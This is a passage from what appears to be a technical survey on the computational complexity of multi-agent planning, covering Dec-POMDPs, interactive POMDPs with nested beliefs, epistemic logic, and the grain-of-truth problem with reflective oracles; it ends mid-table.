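Sharing information reduces the number of possible prescriptions. If each rover learns everything the other did and saw after a one-step delay, only its newest observation is private, so it has 3² = 9 prescriptions at every step. But the coordinator then has a longer shared history to consider. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, prove that sharing cannot keep both the number of possible shared histories and the number of possible combinations of private information small if the agents remember all their own actions and observations. The product of these two numbers at step h is at least (OA)^(h−1), where O and A are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. For the rovers, this is 36⁹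 at step 10, or about 10¹⁴.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact translation of a Dec-POMDP into a fully observed, deterministic MDP. Each state of the new MDP is an "occupancy state", a probability distribution over the states of the world and the agents' histories. Updating this distribution requires a full model of how the world changes and what each agent will observe. The translation is therefore useful for planning, but agents that have to learn how their world works can't use it without further assumptions.

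### Teams whose members hardly affect each other

Some teams have much easier problems because their members interact very little. Goldman and Zilberstein consider Dec-MDPs in which neither agent's movements or observations depend on the other's. An example is two rovers that know their own positions and never get in each other's way, but share a reward for meeting. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each rover then needs to know only its current position and the time. With 100 positions and 20 steps, its policy is a table of 2,000 entries instead of one entry for every route it might have taken. The problem is in NP because an algorithm can evaluate a pair of such tables in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete.

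The problem becomes P-complete if there is also only one meeting place and every move has the same penalty, since each rover can take its quickest route. The same holds for several meeting places if a rover never gains by changing its destination on the way. Having a goal does not by itself lower the complexity, because goal-directed Dec-MDPs without the independence conditions are still NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the independence conditions lower the complexity when the agents' combined observations don't reveal the full state, as when the rovers can't sense the terrain.

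Communication reduces worst-case complexity only if the penalty for sending messages is low enough. If the rovers can tell each other everything without penalty and their combined observations reveal the state, their planning problem becomes a fully observed MDP, which is P-complete. If messages carry a penalty, Goldman and Zilberstein find no reduction in worst-case complexity. In some instances the penalty may be so high that the agents do best to stay silent, and those instances are as hard as before.

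Small changes can also make the easy cases hard. In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein reverse the first condition. They let the agents' movements and observations affect each other but give each agent a separate reward that depends only on its own situation, with the team's total rising whenever either reward rises. This problem is NEXP-complete, even when each agent fully observes its own situation and the only link between them is that one agent's action can determine which actions are available to the other. In their example, two people ignore each other but share a rowboat, so if one takes it across the stream, the other can't.

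In each proof, the remaining link is enough to rebuild the tiling interrogation. When the links are specific events, such as one agent finishing a task that the other needs, the problem is NEXP-complete if the number of links can grow in proportion to the number of states, and in NP if it grows only logarithmically. Allen and Zilberstein stress that these are worst-case results and that specialised methods have solved interesting instances of both kinds in reasonable time. But a designer who wants a guarantee has to show that the agents interact rarely, because keeping the interactions simple isn't enough.

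Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that if each agent's action may depend only on its latest observation, finding a good set of policies is NP-complete for any number of agents, including one. The gap in complexity between one agent and two therefore appears only when agents can use their histories, which they also need to work together well.

### What shared information buys

For teams whose members do interact, Liu and Zhang asked whether information sharing could make planning tractable. They first looked for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither agent can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy. Every joint optimum is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can be worse than the optimum, as when two rovers both go to the worse site.

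Even this weaker goal is PSPACE-hard if the agents share information but their observations may be uninformative, because with full sharing the team is equivalent to a single agent facing an arbitrary POMDP. It is also PSPACE-hard if the observations satisfy the observability condition of Golowich and colleagues but the agents share nothing. For example, one agent might see the whole state but have no influence over anything, while the other controls everything and sees almost nothing. Their combined observations are perfectly informative, but the second agent still has to solve a hard POMDP.

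Under both conditions, Liu and Zhang obtain a quasi-polynomial algorithm for several standard patterns of sharing. In one, each agent learns the other's actions and observations one step late. In another, neither agent can affect how the state changes, and they share their observations after a fixed delay. The algorithm keeps a compressed version of the shared history and plans backwards over it with prescriptions. It need not list all A^P prescriptions, because the expected reward is linear in each agent's prescription when the other's is fixed. A related algorithm can learn an approximate equilibrium from a quasi-polynomial number of samples.

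A joint optimum requires more. At each step, the planner has to find the best pair of prescriptions, and Liu and Zhang prove that this step alone is NP-hard for two agents. The expected reward is linear in either prescription separately but not in both together, so a search that improves one at a time can get stuck, as it did with the two meeting sites. They identify three kinds of structure that make the step easy:

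- Only one agent at a time affects how the state changes, the others' actions stay private, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that one agent's can always be worked out from the other's.
- The problem splits into separate parts, one for each agent, with separate rewards.

Given observability, most of their sharing patterns have one of the first two structures, though some need an added assumption about the reward. Finding a near-optimal joint plan then takes quasi-polynomial time. The pattern in which both agents learn everything one step late also needs the third structure, and that structure leaves the agents little to coordinate. Liu and Zhang note that Altabaa and Yang (2024) allow more general patterns of information but use learning algorithms that rely on intractable subroutines.

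### When teams compete

All the results on joint optima assume that the agents share a goal. Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied two opposing teams of equal size and asked whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward whatever the second team does. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, a class that contains NEXP and may be larger. An oracle is a hypothetical subroutine that answers any question from a given class in one step.

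For the upper bound, a solver guesses the first team's policies and builds an exponentially large game in which those policies are part of the environment. Each state of this game records the full history, so the second team needs no memory. One oracle query then determines whether the second team has a successful reply. The lower bound uses a tiling contest in which the first team must tile a square so that the second team cannot continue the pattern from the square's last row across another square of the same size. The proof checks each team's tiling by comparing two agents' answers, so each team needs two agents. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved the same upper bound for one agent against one opponent but left the exact complexity open.

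## What does it cost to model another agent's beliefs level by level?

A Dec-POMDP planner chooses the policies of both agents, but an agent often controls only its own policy and has to predict what the other will do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) defined the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for this situation. An I-POMDP describes the problem from the viewpoint of one agent, i, which has beliefs about the physical world and about another agent, j. The two agents may have different goals.

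### A state that contains a model

In an I-POMDP, agent i plans over interactive states, each of which pairs a physical state with a model of agent j. Some models are simple rules, such as "j picks each action with equal probability". In an intentional model, j has a belief, a reward function, and a set of actions and sensors, and does whatever is best given that belief.

If i models j and j models i, the models could contain one another without end, which raises computability problems of its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a finitely nested version from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and the other agent's level-0 models, a level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on. For an agent i at level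 l, the set of interactive states is

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l − 1),

where S is the set of physical states and M(j, l − 1) is the set of models of j up to level l − 1. These levels match the ones used for the kitchen robot.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agent i cannot directly observe or change agent j's model. Agent i can influence j's beliefs only by changing something j observes, as the woman in the kitchen does when she reaches for the plate.

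After acting and receiving an observation oᵢ, agent i gives each new interactive state (s′, m′) a probability proportional to

Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ).

Here b is i's old belief, T gives the probability of the next physical state, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ give the probabilities of the two agents' observations. The sum covers every old state s, model m, action aⱼ and observation oⱼ that would turn m into m′. The factor P(aⱼ | m) has no counterpart in an ordinary POMDP update, and agent i can find it only by solving j's planning problem. Agent i must also compute how j would update its own belief after each observation j might have received. If j is at level 1 or higher, simulating j's update means simulating the update of the agent that j imagines, and so on down to level 0.

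### Two players and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the update with a game for two players, Ida and Jon. They face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. On each turn, a player can listen or open a door. The prize is worth 10, the tiger −100 and listening −1. A listener hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85, and can also hear with 90% accuracy whether the other player's door creaked. When either player opens a door, the game places the tiger behind a random door for the next turn. Jon's actions don't change Ida's immediate reward, so they matter to her only because they can move the tiger.

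Ida is at level 1. She gives each door a 0.5 probability of hiding the tiger and knows that Jon does too. She listens and hears a growl from the left but no creak. To update her belief, she first solves Jon's POMDP and finds that his best action was to listen. She then considers what he may have heard. A growl from the left would have raised his probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, while one from the right would have lowered it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, he hears it there with probability 0.85, so the combination "tiger on the left, Jon at 0.85" starts with a probability of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425.

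Finally, Ida accounts for her own observation, a growl from the left with no creak. Its probability is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left, and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. She multiplies each combination by the matching probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Tiger | Jon's probability for "left" | Before Ida's observation | After Ida's observation |
|---|---|---|---|
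| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Ida now believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, just as she would if she were alone. But she also has a detailed model of Jon. If they both listen again and he hears a second growl from the same side as his first, his confidence will reach 0.97. With one turn left, he will then open the other door, because opening is better than listening once he is more than 90% sure. The tiger will move, and Ida's evidence about its location will be worthless. A level-0 Ida could not foresee this, because she would expect Jon to open doors at a fixed rate.

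Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 player, who models Jon's beliefs, with a player who treats his actions as noise. Modelling Jon makes no difference in a one-turn game, but the level-1 player has a higher expected reward in games of two or three turns. In the three-turn game, even if Ida starts with no idea what Jon believes, her first observation lets her predict with probability 0.966 that he will listen next. Under the noise model, this probability stays at 0.8.

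### Counting the planning problems

A solver can start with the level-0 models, which are all POMDPs. Their solutions give the probabilities of the other agent's actions, which let the solver treat each level-1 model as a POMDP too, and then each level-2 model. If every model contains M models from the level below, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs. With M = 10 and l = 3, the agent has to solve 1,000 POMDPs at level 0, 100 at level 1, 10 at level 2, and its own at level 3. Raising l to 4 increases the number at level 0 to 10,000.

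This count may be too high or too low. If all the models at one level contain the same ten models from the level below, the solver can solve each of the ten once and reuse the answer, which leaves only about 30 problems. But the higher-level problems are much larger than the lower-level ones, because their states include the other agent's beliefs, which branch with every action and observation. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, tested a level-1 planner on a game with ten physical states. The planner had to handle 66,110 interactive states for a horizon of 2 and 1,587,010 for a horizon of 3.

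M^l describes the work done by one method, so it isn't a lower bound on the problem's difficulty. For a lower bound, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that finitely nested I-POMDPs are PSPACE-hard for finite horizons. This follows because any POMDP is an I-POMDP in which the other agent has no effect. For the same reason, the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable.

The upper bound is less clear. In a footnote, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the finite-horizon problem "usually PSPACE-complete" because the number of states is likely to exceed the horizon, but this remark is not a proof. A matching upper bound is plausible when there are few levels and the input lists every initial model. Instead of storing j's whole policy, a solver could then recompute j's action after each history, reusing the same memory. This sketch does not cover the original definition, which lets i's belief range over infinitely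 many models of j.

### What a chain of best responses gives up

Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete because the planner has to search over pairs of policies. An I-POMDP solver avoids that search by working one level at a time. It fixes the level-0 policy, finds the level-1 best response, fixes that, and moves up. In the four-step rover example, which has about 206 trillion pairs of policies, even a solver that tried every policy at levels 0 and 1 would examine only about 29 million. It could do much less work than that, because the problem at each level is a POMDP once the other rover's policy is fixed.

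Modeling beliefs level by level may lead to a poor pair of policies. In the rover example, meeting in the north is worth 10 and meeting in the south is worth 6. If the level-0 rover treats the other as noise that ends up in the south 70% of the time, going north is worth 3 on average and going south 4.2, so it goes south. The level-1 rover's best response is to go south too, as is that of every rover above it, so the rovers earn 6 instead of 10 however many levels are added.

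In other games, an extra level helps. In the paperclip example, the total rises from 47.84 to 51 when the human goes up a level by best-responding to a robot that takes her literally.

The chain also assumes that the other agent is at a lower level. A level-2 agent has no model of an opponent at level 2 or 3 and may fail to predict its actions. But an I-POMDP agent can plan alone, without a shared goal or prior agreement. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open when such agents would reach an equilibrium.

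### Is the depth of nesting to blame?

van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, studied a task in which nobody plans and an observer only has to keep track of who believes what. Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs with possible worlds instead of probabilities. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. An event model lists the events that may have just happened, the conditions and effects of each, and which of them each agent considers possible.

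Van de Pol and colleagues use a standard psychological test as their example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The observer has to decide whether a statement such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is true after these events. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete when there can be many events and the statement can be arbitrary. Each update pairs every world with every event that could happen in it, so the number of worlds can multiply. Starting from two worlds, twenty updates with two possible events each can produce about two million worlds.

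To find out what causes the difficulty, they used parameterized complexity, which asks whether a problem becomes manageable when certain features of the input stay small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) × p(n), where k measures those features, n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. The function f may grow exponentially, which does little harm while k is small. They considered seven features:

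- the number of agents
- the number of basic facts
- the number of updates
- the number of possible events per update
- the length of the events' conditions
- the length of the statement to check
- the statement's depth of nesting, which is one for "Sally believes" and two for "Anne believes that Sally believes"

Limiting both the number of updates and the number of events per update makes the problem tractable, because together these limits restrict how much the number of worlds can grow. Keeping the depth of nesting small does not make it tractable.

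Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, settled the 14 combinations of features, out of 128, that van de Pol and colleagues had left open. They proved that the problem stays hard even if every feature except the number of updates is small, so any tractable case must limit the number of updates. Their proof uses four agents and a fixed set of facts to simulate a computer that tries many guesses in parallel. The worlds represent the computer's memory, and each update carries out one step of the computation.

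Limiting the number of updates is not enough by itself. It is enough when combined with a limit on the events per update, or with limits on all of the following: the number of agents, the number of facts, the length of the conditions and the length of the statement. Replacing the limit on the statement's length with a limit on its depth makes the problem hard again. This hardness result relies on the unproven assumption that W[1], a class of parameterized problems, contains some that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The result for unlimited updates assumes only that P ≠ NP.

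Even a small model can represent deeply nested knowledge. Bolander and Lequen describe two generals who communicate through a messenger who may be captured. Each successful delivery adds a level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge. After ten deliveries they have ten levels, but the model contains only twelve worlds.

These results are compatible with the M^l estimate for I-POMDPs. In the logical problem, the initial beliefs are part of the input and the observer only has to update them, whereas each level of an I-POMDP adds new planning problems. Limiting the nesting does not make I-POMDPs tractable either, since they are already PSPACE-hard at level 0.

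### Faster approximate solvers

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) replaces the exact belief with a random sample of interactive states, called particles. Each particle contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, whose belief may itself be a set of particles. The algorithm solves the model in each particle, simulates the other agent's action and belief update, and then gives more weight to the particles that fit the new observation. In the tiger game, a level-1 update with 1,000 particles took 0.33 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for a method that used a regular grid of 1,000 points. At level 2, the particle method took almost 12 minutes and the grid method took 77 minutes.

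The speed-up fell from more than 250-fold to less than 7-fold with one extra level because the algorithm draws N particles at every level and so has to solve on the order of N^l models at level l. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could bound the loss of reward from this sampling only at level 1, and only loosely. For a two-step tiger game with 1,000 particles, the bound was 41.53 and the loss they observed was zero. They saw little hope of a useful bound at higher levels, where a small error in the other agent's simulated belief may completely change its predicted action.

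Another approach is to merge models that lead to the same behaviour. On the last turn of the tiger game, Jon will listen if his probability that the tiger is behind the left door is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Ida can therefore replace infinitely many possible beliefs with three groups, one for each action he might take. With more turns to play, she can merge two models only if they also lead to the same actions after every future observation. Merging them doesn't make her predictions of Jon's actions less accurate, but Sonu and Doshi (2012) note in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* that finding exactly which models are equivalent requires solving them.

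Sonu and Doshi instead represent the other agent as a finite-state controller, a graph whose nodes specify actions and whose links give the next node after each observation. An interactive state is then a physical state plus a node. Their algorithm improves the controllers in turn, starting at level 0, and keeps the number of nodes fixed during each round. It was the first to go beyond level 2. They tested it on the tiger game and a machine-maintenance problem.

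| Nesting level | Tiger game: seconds | Tiger game: average reward | Maintenance: seconds | Maintenance: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 11.34 | 15 | 20.22 |
| 2 | 1,109 | 12.48 | 39 | 20.55 |
| 3 | 3,533 | 13.00 | 117 | 21.28 |
| 4 | 3,232 | 13.22 | 157 | 21.36 |

The best earlier method earned only 5.34 at level 1 of the tiger game and 3.15 at level 2. Going from level 1 to level 4 raised the new algorithm's reward by about 17% and its running time almost 47-fold. On a larger problem, where a drone chases a fugitive across a 5 × 5 grid, level 1 took more than two hours and level 2 ran well past the time limit. The algorithm can also get stuck at a controller that no small change improves, so it isn't guaranteed to come close to the best policy.

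Hoang and Low's I-POMDP Lite simplifies the problem itself by assuming that the other agent sees the full state and believes that everyone else does too. The planner can then predict the other agent's actions by solving one or two MDPs per level, without tracking that agent's beliefs. It uses these predictions in a single POMDP of its own, which it solves approximately. The total computation grows linearly with both the horizon and the number of levels.

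In the ten-state game, the standard level-1 planner took 177 seconds to plan two steps ahead and ran out of memory at three. I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps ahead in 24 seconds. It also scored higher against an opponent with imperfect sensors, 17.43 to 13.33, even though the standard planner's assumptions matched that opponent exactly. I-POMDP Lite's longer horizon more than made up for its cruder model. Against an opponent that saw everything, I-POMDP Lite scored 24.67 and the standard planner scored −37.88.

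Hoang and Low proved that the reward lost is at most proportional to the error in the predicted action probabilities. They expect this error to be small when the other agent's sensors are accurate. However, I-POMDP Lite cannot represent a false belief. It would predict that Sally will look for her marble in the box, and that a woman who wants coffee will not reach for a pot she wrongly thinks is full. An assistant that has to infer people's goals from their mistakes needs a model that can represent false beliefs.

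### Language models as estimators

Recent work uses large language models to supply the numbers that an I-POMDP needs. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about what characters in a story or video believe and want. A language model extracts the events, suggests a few possible values for each hidden belief or goal, and estimates probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. The system discards unlikely suggestions and combines the rest by Bayes' rule. For questions about what one person thinks another believes, it uses the interactive states of an I-POMDP, which here contain the physical state, the other person's goal, and the other person's lower-level belief.

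AutoToM also chooses how complex its model should be. It starts with a few mental variables and adds others, or looks further back in the story, if the answer is still too uncertain. It scores each candidate model as −H − αn, where H is the entropy of the answer (a measure of its uncertainty), n is the number of mental variables and α is a fixed weight. Zhang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks.

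AutoToM avoids the most computationally demanding part of the I-POMDP update because the language model estimates P(aⱼ | m) directly instead of solving j's planning problem. Its accuracy therefore depends on the language model's estimates, and it has no error bound like the one for I-POMDP Lite. It also scores models by the confidence of their answers, not their correctness, so a model that gives a confident wrong answer can score higher than one whose uncertainty is justified. AutoToM only infers beliefs and goals or predicts someone's next action, so an assistant using it would still have to plan its own actions.

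## What happens if the nesting of beliefs never stops?

A finitely nested I-POMDP has level-0 models at the bottom, and a solver works upwards from them. Without a bottom level, the solver has nowhere to start, because each simulated belief update requires simulating another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore call the solutions of infinitely nested I-POMDPs "asymptotically computable". A solver can approximate the exact answer by cutting off the nesting at deeper and deeper levels, but in general it never reaches it.

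Many agents with infinitely nested beliefs correspond to no program, partly because there are too many possible agents of this kind. A program is a finite string of symbols, so one could list all programs one after another, but no such list can contain every one of these agents.

Self-reference can prevent even two programs from correctly predicting each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that correctly predict each other and play the best reply. A then shows the same side as B, and B shows the opposite side to A. No pair of coins fits both rules, so at least one program must predict wrongly or never finish. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi liken this obstacle to the halting problem. They credit Nachbar and Zame with proving in 1996 that an agent whose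 behaviour is computable may have to act suboptimally against others.

### Trouble from level 2

Even finitely nested beliefs can be uncomputable. In the tiger game, Jon's level-0 belief is a single number, his probability that the tiger is behind the left door. Ida's level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each location of the tiger, showing how likely she thinks each value of Jon's number is. A level-2 belief assigns probabilities to such pairs of curves. Since a curve can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz conclude that beliefs nested two or more levels deep are only partial recursive functions, meaning that a program can compute them for some lower-level beliefs but not all.

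The modeller can avoid the problem by restricting the complexity of the lower-level beliefs, for example by allowing only curves with a bounded number of parameters. Using a short list of candidate models also avoids it. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used specific examples in their level-2 experiments and did not attempt a general language for nested beliefs.

### A grain of truth

Game theorists ran into the same regress when they studied learning. Suppose two players repeat a game forever and see each other's actions. Each has a prior over the other's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. A prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the other player's actual strategy a positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if both priors contain one, the players learn to predict each other and their play approaches an approximate equilibrium.

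This condition is circular. Each player's actual strategy is a best response to a prior, so the set of strategies that the players consider possible must contain the best responses to priors over that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same kind. If the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, the best response is no longer in the set.

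*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this failure is common. In many repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs each adopt a strategy that the other had ruled out. For example, suppose each player in matching pennies is sure that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. After almost any history, one side of the coin looks at least slightly better, so a player who optimises shows that side with certainty. Each player is therefore wrong to believe that the other is randomising at a fixed rate.

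A more general version of the theorem followed in Nachbar (2003), *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. It concerns the set of strategies that each player considers possible for the other, and three conditions on these sets:

- **Learnability:** if both players use strategies from the sets, their forecasts become accurate, except perhaps at a vanishing share of steps.
- **Diversity:** the sets include simple variations on their members. For every strategy that randomises, there is a deterministic one that uses only actions the original takes with more than some minimum probability. For every deterministic strategy of one player, the other player's set contains strategies that track it and respond by any fixed rule, such as "always show the opposite".
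- **Consistency:** each player has a nearly best response within the set that the other considers possible.

Nachbar proves that no beliefs satisfy all three conditions if both players care little enough about the future and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. For some games, including matching pennies, the result holds however much the players care about the future. It does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with impatient players, because defecting is a dominant action.

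The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy beats it in every round. Diversity means that the first player considers this twin possible, and learnability means that the player would come to predict it. But a player who predicts a loss in every round would switch, so no deterministic strategy in the set can be a best response. No randomising strategy in the set can be nearly optimal either, because its deterministic variation would then be nearly optimal too.

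Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that choosing a less diverse prior offers no escape in some games. Their result places no restriction on the players' priors or learning rules, but it assumes that the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, is added to every payoff. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. Both players observe all actions and always play optimally given their forecasts.

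In matching pennies, both players can predict well only if they randomise. If both chose a side for certain and both predicted correctly, one of them would want to switch. But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. For players who care only about the current round, there are finitely many possible histories at each step, and so finitely many forecasts. Because the payoffs are drawn at random, the probability that any of those forecasts produces an exact tie is zero. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their strategies do not approach an equilibrium. The long-run averages can still settle down, so an outside observer might see heads about half the time.

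### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem by giving all players access to the same reflective oracle. A query to this oracle consists of a program T that may use random numbers, an input x, and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle returns 1 if T outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and 0 if T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. T may itself query the oracle, so some answers concern programs that depend on those same answers.

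This seems to allow a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returns 1, the program always outputs 0, so the oracle is wrong. If the oracle always returns 0, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong again.

The oracle avoids this contradiction because it can randomise when the true probability is exactly p. If it returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which makes the query a borderline case where any answer is allowed. If a program might run forever and produce no output, the oracle can also assign the missing probability to either output, as long as its answers stay consistent with one another.

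An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, whose expected values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and queries whether this probability is above 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes α. Calculating the two values more and more precisely would also settle this case, but it would never settle an exact tie. With the oracle, a tie leads to a random choice. If two players who know each other's programs play one round of matching pennies this way, the only consistent answers are fair coin flips.

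Programs with access to the oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy. They can also compute the best responses to priors over all the strategies such programs can compute, so the players' priors can contain a grain of truth.

### What "limit-computable" buys

The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues constructed one by searching through partial oracles. At stage k, a partial oracle covers only the first k queries on a fixed list, and its probabilities of returning 1 are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search runs each program for at most k steps and checks that the results do not contradict these probabilities. It then adds the next query and refines the probabilities, backtracking if no consistent extension exists. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search revises each answer only finitely often, and the answers converge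 to those of a reflective oracle.

This makes the oracle limit-computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, but there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is limit-computable in the same sense. A program can guess that another program never stops, then change its guess if the other program stops. The final guess is always right, but nobody can be sure that a guess of "never stops" is final. Leike and colleagues show that reflective oracles are not computable and cannot be relied on to solve the halting problem.

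Limit-computability is much weaker than the guarantee for discounted POMDPs, where a planner can calculate in advance how many steps it must consider to keep the error below a chosen level. The search for a reflective oracle provides no such number and no bound on its running time, so it does not place the players' problem in PSPACE, NEXP or any other class defined by limited time or memory.

A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee good play if the players have to learn the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats the sequence α, α, β and the other always plays α, because each has a prior that gives a high probability to earning nothing forever after any deviation. Neither experiments, so they never discover that they could do better. Players can avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which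 a player draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If all the players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response converges to 1 in any computable game.

### The 2025 extension and the shared oracle

The 2016 paper asserted that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also applies to its players when they know the game, but it did not fully prove this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing construction. It shows that Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs eventually play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium. The players don't need to experiment artificially or know that their opponents are Bayesian. The paper also extends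 reflective oracles to more than two possible outputs.

According to Wyeth and colleagues, the earlier impossibility theorems do not apply to their set of strategies because it violates the part of Nachbar's diversity condition that requires a deterministic variation on every randomising strategy. To show this, they construct a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list and does the opposite of what the oracle returns. Every deterministic strategy in the set is somewhere on the list, so at some step it takes an action that the constructed strategy never takes at that step.

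Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It needs payoffs drawn from a continuous range, but the new result covers only computable games, of which there are countably many. The oracle's treatment of programs that never finish can also influence the players' forecasts, which leaves enough freedom to make the expected values of heads and tails exactly equal.

Every player must use the same oracle, which is a weakness. Different reflective oracles can give different answers when a game has several equilibria. In the rover example, "both go north" and "both go south" are each consistent. If the two rovers used different oracles, one could go north while the other went south. A shared oracle therefore settles in advance part of what the players would otherwise have to learn about each other. Nachbar had similarly concluded from the 2003 theorem that beliefs need some built-in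 assumption about equilibrium to be both learnable and consistent.

Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They treat separately the case of an agent that predicts its own future actions. The assumption is also more natural there, because the agent can use one oracle for itself and its environment.

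### Infinite depth in a finite model

A finite description can sometimes capture infinitely deep beliefs. *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi) describes a robot and a human who gather food together. The human may or may not dislike working with robots. Each player has four possible types, and a table lists each type's beliefs about the human's preferences and the other player's type. For example, one type of robot is certain that the human does not dislike working with robots and is of type 1. A type-1 human is certain of having no such dislike and of working with that type of robot. Following the table back and forth between the players gives the robot's belief about the human's belief about the robot's belief, and so on to any depth.

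Common knowledge is another infinite regress with a finite test. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a model made of possible worlds, each agent's uncertainty links a world to the others that agent considers possible. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world reachable through a chain of these links, which a computer can check in time proportional to the size of the model. In the example of the two generals, however many messages get through, a chain of links still leads to a world in which the first messenger never arrived, so the first message is not common knowledge.

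*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts Robert Aumann's result that rational Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot disagree about a probability if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. It also warns that the shared prior is a problematic assumption and that it may be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge.

Planning to change what others know is much harder than checking what they know now. Epistemic planning means finding a sequence of actions that achieves a goal such as "Anne knows where the marble is, and Sally doesn't know that she knows". Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that whether such a plan exists is undecidable with several agents, though it is decidable with one. Tracking beliefs through a given list of events is PSPACE-complete, but there is no limit on how many events a plan may need. Each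 action can create new levels of knowledge, so the model can keep growing, and a suitable set of actions can simulate any computer program.

### Repeatedly normalising a matrix

Wang, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto studied a cooperative regress that has a computable limit. A teacher chooses an action to convey a hypothesis, and a learner interprets the action knowing the teacher chose it for this purpose. Their reasoning about each other amounts to repeatedly rescaling a matrix.

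Suppose the woman in the kitchen is equally likely to want a refill or to be clearing the table. If she wants a refill, she reaches for the cup with probability 0.8 and for the plate with probability 0.2. If she is clearing up, she reaches for either with probability 0.5. These four numbers form a matrix with actions as rows and goals as columns:

| | Refill | Clearing |
|---|---|---|
| **Cup** | 0.8 | 0.5 |
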